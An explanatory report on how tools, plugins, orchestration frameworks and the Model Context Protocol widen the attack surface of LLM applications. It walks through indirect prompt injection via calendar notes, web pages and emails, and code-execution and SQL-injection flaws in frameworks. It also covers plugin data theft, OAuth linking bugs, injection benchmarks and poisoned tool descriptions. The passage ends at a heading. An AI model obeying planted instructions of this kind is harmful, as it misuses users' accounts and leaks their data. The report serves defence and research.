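# Tools, plugins and orchestration frameworks as an attack surface of LLM applications

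## How a model calls a tool, and where an attacker can get in

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It can describe how to send an email but cannot send one by itself, so developers connect it to tools, which are software functions that the model can request, such as "send mail" or "read file". The program around the model, called the orchestrator, gives it a list of available tools, runs the calls it requests and returns the results. Many developers build their orchestrator with an orchestration framework, a library or platform such as LangChain, LangGraph or Langflow. A plugin is a packaged set of tools from an outside developer that a user adds to an assistant, like a browser extension. An agent is a model and orchestrator that call tools repeatedly until they finish a task.

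Tools enlarge an LLM application's attack surface, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. A chatbot without tools has a small attack surface, mostly whatever the user types or pastes. Adding a mail tool extends it to every message in the inbox, every address a message could go to, and the code that sends the mail. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from five countries state that each component of an agent widens the attack surface.

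### One harmless request

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find this week's budget meeting and email its time to a colleague, Priya. The assistant has two tools, one that searches a calendar and one that sends email. When the user set up the assistant, the calendar and email services each issued an access token, a credential that lets a program act on an account without the password. In the simplest arrangement, the orchestrator stores both tokens and doesn't give them to the model.

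The orchestrator first sends the model text containing the application's standing instructions, the user's sentence and the tool definitions. Each definition gives the tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does, and a list of the arguments it takes. The model reads the definition as prose, even though it looks like configuration. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that the definitions go into the system message, the block of standing instructions that frames a conversation, and Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar arrangement for its Claude models. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and advises at least three or four sentences for each tool. Because the description is meant to steer the model, anyone who writes it can influence what the model does. The only credential used at this point is the orchestrator's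 own key to the model provider's service, and the user's two tokens stay where they are stored.

The model replies with text in an agreed format that names the calendar tool and gives "budget" and a range of dates as its arguments. The request contains no access token, and nothing has happened to the calendar yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

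Next the orchestrator checks that the requested tool exists, that the required arguments are present, and that the date argument is a date. OpenAI offers a strict mode that does part of this checking earlier by restricting the model's output to the declared arguments. If the request is well formed, the orchestrator attaches the calendar token and runs the search, which is the first use of the user's authority. The calendar service receives a properly authenticated query from the user's account, and nothing in the query shows that a language model composed it.

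The tool returns a calendar entry with a time (Thursday at three), a title, a list of attendees and some notes. The orchestrator adds this to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the result is placed in a block marked as a tool result, inside a message with the same role as the user's own messages. The model then writes a second request, to email Priya the time. The orchestrator checks the request's form, attaches the mail token and sends the email. A confirmation comes back as more text, and the model writes a closing sentence for the user. Because that reply requests no tool, the loop ends. The job took two tool calls and three passes through the model, which never received a credential.

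Developers can choose where tools run and where credentials are kept. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code and the loop on its own servers, and several searches may finish before the application receives anything. When an application reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, a separate program may hold the token. In its guide to secure deployment, Anthropic recommends a stricter arrangement, in which a proxy outside the agent's environment adds credentials to outgoing requests. If someone carelessly leaves keys in a folder of code, an agent with permission to read that folder can read the keys too.

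Keeping tokens out of the model's text is worthwhile because the model then cannot leak them, but it does not prevent misuse. The mail tool sends with the user's authority whenever it receives a well-formed request, so an attacker who can trigger such a request does not need the token.

### Whose request is it?

Suppose the sender of the invitation used the notes in the calendar entry to instruct the assistant to mail the user's schedule to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, its next request names the mail tool and supplies a valid address and body text, just as the request to mail Priya did. The orchestrator's check correctly passes the request, because the mail tool can process it. The check cannot establish whose words led to the request, because the request does not include that information.

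A model generates each token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, including the standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's notes. There is no reliable record of which part influenced the output. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *ToFu* that people who write tools should treat an argument as untrusted even when it fits the declared form. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. Someone who sees the request before it runs may well notice an odd address, but that depends on their knowledge of the task, which no check of form can replace.

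Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022, and early discussion assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to get round a chatbot's rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described how an attacker could instead put instructions into material that someone else's model would later retrieve, such as a web page or an email, without ever touching the application. The paper named this indirect prompt injection.

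To test prompt injection through tools, researchers built a chat application that could search the web, fetch pages, read and send mail, read an address book and keep notes between sessions. Every tool returned prepared content, so no real account was at risk. In one demonstration, an incoming email carried instructions that led the model to read the address book and forward the message to the contacts listed there, where other models with mail tools could pick it up. In another, the model saved the injected instructions to its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then it followed the instructions again.

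Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page that were hidden from visitors were enough to steer it. At the time, Bing Chat's filter ended a session when a user typed a known rule-breaking prompt, but it did not stop the same sort of text when it came in through the page-reading tool.

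The researchers showed that these attacks were possible but did not report how often they succeed. One variant, aimed at a code-completion assistant, was much less effective inside larger programs. Models have also changed a great deal since early 2023, and Anthropic trains its own to resist such instructions while still advising controls that would hold if a model failed. The paper's account of the mechanism still applies. A tool that reads brings in text that outsiders may have written, and instructions in that text can lead the model to misuse a tool that acts. Some tools do both. A web search brings in text but also sends out a query, and Greshake and colleagues showed that a model could pass a user's name to an attacker inside that query.

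### The confused deputy

This problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, so the operators had given it permission to write in its home directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user gave the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

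Every line of the program was correct when its author wrote it. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its operators, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. The term "confused deputy" now means a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. The meeting assistant fits this definition closely because it carries out a stranger's instruction with the user's mail account.

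Hardy also points out that the code that wrote the debugging file became unsafe when the operators extended the compiler's permissions, although nobody had changed that code. Similarly, an assistant that only summarises a calendar can do limited harm with a malicious note, but once a developer adds a mail tool, the calendar tool becomes dangerous too. A review of each tool by itself will miss this.

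His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would have held one for the statistics file, and the user would have had to supply another for the debugging output. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have given one to the compiler. Capabilities would partly protect the assistant too. An orchestrator could grant permission to email only Priya, and a request to email anyone else would fail whatever the calendar notes contained. The notes could still give a false meeting time, which the permitted email would pass on. Something also has to turn the user's sentence into a permission, and the protection is lost if a model does this after reading the notes.

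The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has adopted Hardy's term. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate routes for them. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says the problem may never be removed entirely. Marking untrusted text, or training models to give it less weight, makes an attack harder but doesn't create that separation. He suggests that designers ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the tools. This test is strict, since a model that resists most injections will usually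 do better than it implies, but it is the right one for rare, serious failures because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works.

An agent can become a confused deputy without any hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. An insider outside the IT group asks it to apply an update and clear the firewall's logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to, and the insider's permissions are never considered. The guidance also gives two simpler examples of excessive access, similar to the meeting example: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and a mail assistant that can write to any inbox. Least privilege, the practice of giving each component only the access its task needs, would not stop either from being confused, but it would limit the damage.

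### Three places to get in

The attacks described so far all come in through the text that the model reads, which includes the user's message, web pages, email, stored notes, the results of earlier tool calls and the tool definitions. An attacker who controls some of this text still depends on the model to act on it, so the outcome varies between models and even between attempts.

An attacker can also target the orchestrator itself, which is ordinary software that parses requests, looks up functions and often holds the tokens for every connected service. If a flaw in it allows remote code execution, the ability to run one's own program on someone else's computer over a network, the attacker could take the calendar and mail tokens together without manipulating the model. Flaws in the lookup are subtler. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency,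 describes orchestrators that matched a tool's name to the wrong software when two tools had similar names, which let attackers get their own code loaded. A more careful model would not prevent this, because the model's request was correct.

An attacker can also get in through the tool's code. An honest developer may have written it badly, so that a search term from the model runs as a command in the calendar's database. Or the developer may be the attacker, or someone may have broken into the developer's systems. A hostile tool receives every argument the model sends it and any token it needs for its work. It also writes the result that goes back to the model, and through that result it can reach the other tools. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool belonging to a purchasing agent and can then change contracts and approve payments,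 because the agent has access to both.

Real attacks often involve more than one entry point. For example, injected text can supply the argument that triggers a flaw in a tool. It is still useful to identify where an attack got in, because different entry points need very different fixes. A patch fixes a flaw in an orchestrator, but no patch to the mail tool would have stopped the calendar note attack, because the mail tool worked as intended.

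### Two meanings of discovery

Calling or attacking a tool requires knowing that it exists. Writers on the subject use "discovery" both for how an application or model finds tools and for how an outsider learns which tools an application has.

Discovery is trivial for the meeting assistant's application because the developer wrote both tools into the program. Larger systems cannot work that way. OpenAI suggests offering a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, and provides a search tool that lets the model search a larger collection and load definitions as needed. Under MCP, the application requests the current list of tools from a server, and that list may change from day to day. The model then chooses partly based on the tools' descriptions, and outsiders can influence that choice. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that models pick tools with persuasive descriptions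 more often, and that attackers publish tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

Outsiders can discover tools without help from the application's developer. Tool definitions are part of a model's standing instructions, and Greshake and colleagues cite earlier work in which users got applications to reveal those instructions. Many tool servers are also reachable over the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233, about 41%, let anyone call their tools without credentials. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed only about 640 from public records in July 2026. It treats that number as a lower bound because the scanning company Censys had estimated more than 21,000 related addresses that May. The totals differ because the methods were different, and nobody has a full census.

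An open server is not always a mistake, since a tool that reports the weather may need no login. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* examined a random selection of the open servers and reported one that gave out real sensitive information. The 41% therefore includes some servers with nothing worth stealing. When an open server does expose something valuable, an attacker can find it through the same tool list that applications use, then call the tools directly without having to trick a model.

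## 2022 to 2024: early frameworks and the ChatGPT plugin store

In early 2022, a developer who wanted a language model to do arithmetic or look things up had to write the orchestrator from scratch. LangChain, an open-source library first released that October, supplied most of that code, and rivals such as LlamaIndex soon did the same. LangChain's basic unit was the chain, a fixed sequence of steps that put a user's question into a template, sent it to a model and processed the reply, which some chains did by running it as a program.

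### Running what the model wrote

LangChain's maths chain shows why that was dangerous. Models of the time were bad at arithmetic but could write simple Python, so the chain asked the model to turn a question into a short program, ran it and reported the answer. Only the template's wording restricted the program to mathematics. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* (2023) describes how the company's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses) got past that wording by entering an instruction to repeat some code. The model complied, and the chain ran the code.

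The same analysis gives a milder example, in which an attacker persuades a shoe shop's chatbot to insult a customer. Both attacks use prompt injection in the same way, but the chatbot has no tools, so the insult is the only damage. With the maths chain, anyone who could influence the model's text could run programs on the application's server, read its files and use any keys it held. The attacker didn't need a flaw in Python to do this.

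NVIDIA's team found the same pattern in two other chains. One called a web service, and an attacker could make it fetch a different address instead. This is called server-side request forgery, and it matters because a server can often reach internal machines that outsiders can't. The other chain wrote and ran database queries. Each flaw has a public identifier, called a CVE: CVE-2023-29374 for the maths chain, CVE-2023-32786 for the web chain and CVE-2023-32785 for the database chain. The maths chain flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

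Someone outside NVIDIA reported the flaw in LangChain's maths chain on the project's public issue tracker on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested the CVE at the end of March because LangChain had not yet fixed the flaw. Version 0.0.141 blocked the specific exploit NVIDIA had found, but the other two chains still looked exploitable in version 0.0.193. LangChain then removed the affected chains from its main library and created a separate package called langchain_experimental.

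NVIDIA traced all three flaws to the mixing of instructions and data, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also blamed in 2025. It advised developers to treat a model's output as if an attacker had written it, and to run each external call with the lowest privilege of anyone who contributed text to the conversation. Under that rule, the meeting assistant could no longer send the user's mail once it had read a stranger's calendar note. NVIDIA also advised against using a plugin that needs authorisation after any other plugin has run, but ChatGPT's plugins, which were public by then, allowed this.

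### Questions that became database commands

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) studied the database chain in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. They built a mock job-listings site with a LangChain chatbot and attacked it. When a user asked for the best-paid jobs in London, LangChain sent the model the question and a description of the database. The model wrote a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. LangChain ran the query and sent the results back to the model, which answered in plain English. The researchers called their attacks prompt-to-SQL injections and ran seven selected examples 30 times each on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

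LangChain's standard template did not restrict which queries the model could write. Plain requests to delete a table, change someone's phone number or list every user's details worked every time. Pedro and colleagues then added a rule to the template against changing data. It stopped a crude attempt to delete the users table, but a longer input that imitated the template's record of a completed query succeeded in every run. They also added a rule that the model return only the records of the person asking. The model followed it by adding a condition to its query, but dropped the condition when the user claimed to be someone else. The researchers knew of no way to write a prompt that was provably safe against every input.

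Two of the attacks were indirect. The researchers planted instructions in a job posting, which the chatbot read when a user asked about vacancies. In one attack, the instructions made the chatbot say there were no jobs. This worked every time on LangChain's SQL chain, which runs a single query per question, and 60% of the time on its SQL agent, which can run several. The other attack needed the agent because it required more than one query. The planted text led the model to replace a user's email address with the attacker's and then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. The attacker could then take over the account through password recovery.

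Changing the model gave only limited protection. Of seven models, two were too unreliable to run as agents at all. GPT-4 was the most resistant and required more elaborate attacks. The team could not reproduce the email attack on it in 2023, but did so in the version they published two years later. On Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, the attack changed the address, but the model either revealed the attack in its answer or got stuck repeating the update. These flaws were hardly a defence, since Pedro and colleagues attributed them to the models' trouble with complicated instructions.

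All this happened on a test site whose chatbot had full rights over every table, a setup the researchers themselves called naive. Their later paper, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), partly addresses this limitation. They installed five existing open-source applications on their own machines and gave two hired security analysts up to three hours with each. All five were vulnerable to at least one attack. The team also trained an attack generator on earlier attack prompts, including some that had failed but looked promising. It found working prompts for 11 of 23 combinations of application, model and attack.

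Some attacks in that test failed because of limits written in the applications' code, whereas limits written in the prompt had not held. One application's code blocked any query that changed data, which prevented the attacks that depended on such changes. Another ran exactly one query per question, which prevented the two-step email attack.

Most of the team's defences follow the same principle. A database account with read-only rights cannot delete a table, whatever the model writes. A program can also rewrite each query so that it returns only the current user's records, which took under two milliseconds on average. Alternatively, the application can load that user's data into the prompt instead of running a query. None of these defences stops a planted posting from falsifying an answer, because the chatbot is allowed to read postings. The researchers therefore used a second model to inspect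 results for suspicious text, which took about 0.4 seconds per check. They considered this a partial measure because an attacker could try to fool the second model too.

Connecting assistants to databases has since become common. In a follow-up article, *Words Become SQL* (2025), Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues say that public reports of anyone destroying a customer database this way remain rare, and suggest that this is partly because disclosure is limited. They may be right, but the frequency of real attacks remains unknown. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) looks more broadly at old web flaws that a model can reintroduce, and treats the database case as one of them.

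### Twenty flaws in eleven frameworks

Pedro's group had started from one component, whereas Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, investigated how widespread the problem was across frameworks. Their program, LLMSmith, searched a framework's source code for functions that run code and traced backwards to the functions an application developer would call with a user's question. The researchers then checked by hand whether a question could actually reach the functions that run code.

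In the final version of the study, ten of the eleven frameworks had at least one flaw. Of the 20 flaws, 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. They usually arose because the framework passed whatever the model wrote to a function that ran it. Framework developers confirmed 17 of the flaws, and 13 received CVEs. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives the figures from the study's first version, which were 13 flaws in six frameworks.

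Some developers had tried to limit what model-written code could do. PandasAI, which answers questions about tables of data, restricted which Python features the code could use, but Liu and colleagues bypassed the restrictions. Auto-GPT, an early agent, ran code inside a container, which is meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer. It was the only framework in which they found no flaw, although other researchers had already found a way to escape its container.

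For the second half of the study, the team gathered 51 public web applications that seemed likely to use such frameworks, 24 with published source code and 27 without. They first had to check whether each application ran code, because a model asked for a program's output will often produce a plausible but made-up answer. So they asked for results that a model could not work out unaided, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length value computed from the string). Twenty applications passed this test. The researchers broke into 17 of the 51, running their own code on the servers of 16 and injecting a database query into the other. They could take lasting control of 14 servers and get full administrator rights on four.

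A third is a poor estimate of the risk. The team had looked for applications that were likely to be vulnerable, which raises the figure. But 13 of the 34 applications they failed to compromise had crashed or malfunctioned, and ten more couldn't run code, which lowers it. Of the 20 applications that gave signs of running code, the team compromised 16. Their success rate was higher for applications with published code (14 of 24) than for those without (3 of 27), partly because they could read the code and partly because many of the closed applications had no code runner to attack.

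Only two applications had real protection around the code they ran. Both ran the model's code in the user's own browser, so an attacker would have been attacking their own machine. Liu and colleagues think this solves the problem, but that it slows loading and limits the choice of software libraries. On the other applications, a break-in could harm all the site's other users. Working on local copies, the researchers altered an application's files so that later users got false answers, and showed how an attacker could collect the access keys that users typed in.

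### Who answers for experimental code?

LangChain labeled its new package "experimental", and there was a reasonable case for this approach. NVIDIA itself described the vulnerable chains as largely examples of what the library could do, separate from its core. If a component exists to run code that a model writes, the only way to remove the danger is to remove the component. The developer who installs it can decide whether to isolate it.

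LlamaIndex took this argument furthest. One of its components answered questions about a table by having the model write Python, which then went through functions named safe_eval and safe_exec that accepted only libraries on an approved list. According to *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, the list included pandas, a data library that can load files from the internet, including a type that runs code when opened. Instructions hidden in someone else's table could therefore lead the model to write a line that passed the check and ran an attacker's program. HiddenLayer reported this on 6 June 2024. LlamaIndex replied the same day that anything in its experimental package was "exempt from CVE's (as its already known)", and that its documentation told users to take precautions in production.

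That reply is stronger for some components than for others. A CVE would add little to the manual for a function that openly runs anything it receives. But safe_exec exists only to restrict what runs, and a developer could reasonably rely on its name. It had also received a CVE in 2023. LlamaIndex issued a fix, which Liu and colleagues bypassed through a third-party library, much as HiddenLayer did later.

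The researchers also answered that people used this code despite the label. Liu's group found 453 public code repositories that called one of six risky functions. For their 2025 paper, Pedro and colleagues searched GitHub and found 559 repositories that mentioned LangChain's database chain, 454 that mentioned its database agent and 94 that mentioned the LlamaIndex equivalent. Many of these were surely abandoned experiments (fewer than half of the 559 had even one star, GitHub's mark of approval), so the totals are weak evidence of use in live services. The 16 servers that Liu's group broke into are better evidence.

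A warning in the documentation also reaches only the developer, not someone who types a password into the finished website. Exempting flaws from CVEs can leave companies unaware of them, since many rely on scanners that compare their software with CVE lists.

Neither side could have settled the matter alone. A framework can ship safer defaults, but when Pedro's group turned their defences into a LangChain add-on, they had to leave out read-only database accounts because only the person running the database can set those up. The argument has also outlasted the components that started it. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 flaws in software built on or around language models, and LangChain and the related LangGraph had further serious flaws in 2025 and 2026.

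### The ChatGPT plugin store

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Outside companies wrote the tools and ran them on their own servers, and users picked them from a store. Wider public release began on 12 May, according to the legal-technology group EDRM.

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) uses the travel site Kayak to show how a plugin worked. Kayak published a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name, its login method and two descriptions of what it did, one for people and one for the model. The manifest linked to an API description, which listed the operations Kayak's server offered (such as searching for flights) and the data each one needed. Once a user switched the plugin on, the description written for the model and the list of operations served as the model's tool definitions. The model used them to choose whether to call Kayak for a question,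 and if it did, ChatGPT sent the request to Kayak's server. A request could include facts the user hadn't typed, such as their country or state.

To use a plugin that worked with private data, the user also had to sign in to the other service and approve ChatGPT's access. The model could then read the user's mail or code through the plugin whenever it selected the plugin to handle a request.

An outside developer wrote both the description shown to users and the one given to the model, and users had no assurance that the two matched. The manifests and API descriptions were also public, so outsiders could read the same information about a plugin that ChatGPT received. Iqbal and colleagues downloaded the manifests of all 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023 and followed the links to the API descriptions.

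OpenAI required plugins to use encrypted connections, communicate only with their own web domain and ask for confirmation before changing a user's data. It also said that it would remove plugins that changed after review. Iqbal and colleagues thought these rules were insufficient and cited developers' experience that OpenAI didn't fully enforce them.

Their main contribution was a taxonomy of the attacks that users, plugins and the platform could carry out against one another, grouped by the attacker's goal. The researchers began with attacks known from websites, phones and smart-home devices and worked out what each party's powers would allow. They then read the plugins' documents for signs that an attack was possible, and when they found any, they installed the plugin and tried the suspicious function. They revised the taxonomy during this work, in June and July 2023. They found that numerous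 plugins had the potential for at least one of the listed attacks. The researchers stress that this potential could come from a bug or careless design as easily as from malice, so the study doesn't give a count of hostile plugins.

### When one plugin's content called another

Meanwhile Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, was showing what could happen when plugins shared a conversation. The first case was a prank in which text planted at the end of a YouTube video's transcript took over the model's reply when someone asked a plugin called VoxScript to summarise the video. In *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Simon Willison (2023), the programmer who named prompt injection, called it the first such attack on a ChatGPT plugin he had seen in the wild.

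A few days later, on 19 May, Rehberger used the same weakness to steal email. The user asked ChatGPT to visit a web page, which it did through a plugin called WebPilot. The model followed instructions on the page and called a second plugin, Zapier, which the user had linked to Gmail, to fetch the latest email. It then used WebPilot again to send a summary of that email to a web address. Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* notes that Rehberger published a screenshot but not the injected text. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* treats the case as a confused deputy problem, which fits because Zapier had permission to read the email and the page's author did not.

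Rehberger called the technique cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. His post *ChatGPT Plugins* shows a page that sets off a flight search on Expedia. A journalist repeated this for Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* by adding a sentence to a copy of an ordinary article. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then started planning a trip to Hawaii and launched Expedia without the user's approval.

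The plugin version was worse than the original attack in one respect, because it made data easier to steal. A browser normally stops a malicious page from reading the other site's reply, so the original attack is mostly useful for making changes on that site. In ChatGPT, the reply entered the model's context, and the model had several ways to send it to an attacker. Rehberger made this point in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. One of the routes he publicised, hiding data in the URL of an image that the chat window loads, outlasted plugins. A later NVIDIA post reports that the company's red team still finds it in new applications.

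The Chat with Code plugin gave ChatGPT access to a user's source code, and Rehberger showed that a web page could use that access. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* acknowledges that OpenAI had by then added guidance about asking users to confirm actions, but the plugin was in the store anyway. OpenAI removed it after Rehberger reported it. On his demonstration page, he had told the model that it didn't need to ask for confirmation, which is a good reason to put the confirmation step in the orchestrator or the tool, where injected text can't cancel it.

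Zapier did something like this by sending users to its own site to approve each request. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a plugin developer named Saif complained that this made the product worse to use and asked whether there was a middle ground. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem for everyone. He had the better argument, because ChatGPT handled both the request and the web page that had prompted it, while Zapier received only the request.

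### Account linking

Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security, found another attack route, which didn't involve the model's judgment. It examined how users linked their accounts in June 2023, and Salt Security (2024) announced the results the following March. Linking relied on OAuth, a standard that lets one service act for a user on another without learning the password. After the user approves, the second service issues a short code, and the first exchanges it for an access token. Whoever presents the code gets access, so both services need to check where it came from, and Salt found three places where they didn't.

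One flaw was in ChatGPT, which did not check that the person returning with an approval code had started the plugin installation. An attacker could send a victim an approval link for the attacker's own plugin, and ChatGPT would install it on the victim's account. The plugin might then receive anything the victim typed.

PluginLab, a framework that many companies used to build plugins, did not check users' identities when it issued codes. An attacker could request a code in someone else's name and take over that person's account on the plugin. With AskTheCode, a GitHub plugin, this gave the attacker access to the victim's private source code without the victim clicking on anything. Several other plugins did not check the address they sent codes to, so a victim who clicked on a doctored link would send the code to the attacker. Salt demonstrated this attack on the Charts plugin.

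OpenAI and the plugin makers fixed the flaws, and Salt found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The flaws were familiar web programming mistakes, and a model that resisted every injected instruction would not have prevented them. Plugins gave attackers more to gain from such mistakes, because one badly checked link could now expose a mailbox or a company's code.

### From plugins to Actions

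By the time Salt published, OpenAI was phasing out plugins. In November 2023 it had introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build and publish. From 19 March 2024 users could no longer install plugins or start new conversations with them, according to a news report carried by the security database Vulners.

A GPT reached outside services through Actions. Its author chose these in advance, so users were less likely to combine tools that nobody had tried together, such as a web reader and a mail tool. But Iqbal and colleagues note that Actions had a similar structure to plugins, so an outside developer's description still guided the model, and the service's reply still entered the model's context. Users also still linked their accounts. Salt Security warned that GPTs carried much the same security risks as plugins.

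### The first test suites

Rehberger's demonstrations showed that an attack could work, but not how often. Two test suites from 2024, *InjecAgent* and AgentDojo, were designed to measure this for agents that use tools. *InjecAgent* tested whether an agent would act on instructions planted in the content that its tools returned. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports that InjecAgent's cases average about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 3,800 for AgentDojo, whose tasks often take several rounds of tool use.

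*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a simulated workplace where an agent could carry out tasks. The first release had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases across four settings: an office with mail and a calendar, a bank, a travel agency and the chat service Slack. Each security case pairs an ordinary request, such as summarising unread mail, with an attacker's goal, such as obtaining the user's calendar. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email.

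When the agent finishes, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the forbidden email was sent or the money was moved, rather than relying on a second model to judge what happened. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as a normal request, to test whether it can do the task at all. Without that check, an agent that was simply unable to carry out the attack would look secure. This problem had appeared in Pedro's study, where the email attack failed on Llama 2 and PaLM 2 because they couldn't follow it.

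The suite's designers acknowledged that their first attacks and defences were fairly simple and that they tested text only. A score from 2024 therefore measures how those models handled those attacks, and is weak evidence of how they would handle an attacker who adapts to a particular defence. Both suites test only what a model does with hostile text, so an agent could pass every case while running on a framework with one of the flaws reported in LLMSmith, or with accounts linked through a faulty plugin.

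AgentDojo has grown to more than 900 combinations of user task and attack. *StepGuard* (2026) still used it to evaluate a defence, alongside a newer suite called AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks are longer and change as the agent works, and some of its outside content contains instructions that the agent should follow. A defence that ignores every instruction in a web page or email would fail those tasks.

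## November 2024 to mid-2025: a shared protocol, and attacks through tool descriptions

OpenAI designed plugins for ChatGPT, and other assistants connected to tools in their own ways. A company that wanted its service to work with several assistants had to write a connector for each one, so ten assistants and ten services could need a hundred connectors. On 25 November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard meant to replace these connectors. Each assistant has an MCP client, which connects to tools, and each service has an MCP server, which offers them, so ten assistants and ten services can work together with ten clients and ten servers.

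Anthropic published the specification with software libraries and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems, and added support to its Claude desktop app. The payments company Block had already adopted MCP, and several makers of programming tools, including Replit and Sourcegraph, were working with it. OpenAI had joined them by March 2025, according to *Model Context Protocol Tool Poisoning Attacks* (Potters, 2025), so a server written for Claude, malicious or not, could now reach users of a rival's products. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one directory listed more than 18,000 servers about a year after the launch.

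### From connection to call

Suppose the meeting assistant now reaches its calendar through an MCP server, which may run on the user's computer or on the internet. When the assistant starts, its client connects to the server. The server declares that it offers tools, and whether it will notify the client when they change.

The client then requests the list of tools. The server returns their definitions, which the assistant adds to the model's context, usually alongside those from every other server the user has connected. The calendar server's text is therefore in the model's context before the user has asked for anything.

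When the user asks about the budget meeting, the model chooses a tool from the combined list, and the client passes the model's call to the server that offers that tool. The rest of the loop runs as before. If the server later adds, removes or rewrites a tool, it notifies the client, which requests the list again and replaces the old definitions with the new ones.

The first Model Context Protocol specification let each application decide how users would see and approve tools. It recommended showing them which tools the model could use and asking them to confirm operations, but required neither.

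The working draft of the Model Context Protocol specification, as it stood in December 2026, keeps the same sequence with some technical changes. Sessions no longer last from one call to the next, so a server that needs to keep something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model a reference to send back later. Change notices go only to clients that have subscribed to them. A server must also offer the same list on every connection, although the list may change over time and may depend on each user's permissions. This makes an unexpected change easier to spot when a server follows the rule, but a malicious server can ignore it.

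The draft also adds advice on tools with the same name, and tells clients to distrust annotations (a server's own labels for how its tools behave) unless they trust the server. In both versions, the list of security advice on tools says clients should check a tool's results before passing them to the model, but neither list has a matching item for tool descriptions.

### A description is also an instruction

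Both versions define the description as "human-readable" text, as if it were documentation for a programmer, but in practice the model reads it every time and the user may never see it. The draft also relies on the model reading the description. It recommends that if a server deletes baskets after a day, the tool's description should state this, so that the model can take this into account when deciding whether to create one.

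A misleading tool description can change what an agent does, whereas a misleading code comment can confuse a programmer but can't change what the program does. ChatGPT's plugins had separate descriptions for the user and the model, but MCP has one for both, and many applications show users only a shortened version or just the tool's name.

Legitimate tool descriptions need instructions, so removing every instruction would not work. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran a simple scanner over 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. It flagged nine, and six of those only mentioned another tool from the same server, for example as a better choice for some task. The scanner also caught only 20 of the researchers' 45 attacks, partly because some of the attacks it missed put their text outside the description.

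### Tool poisoning and its three forms

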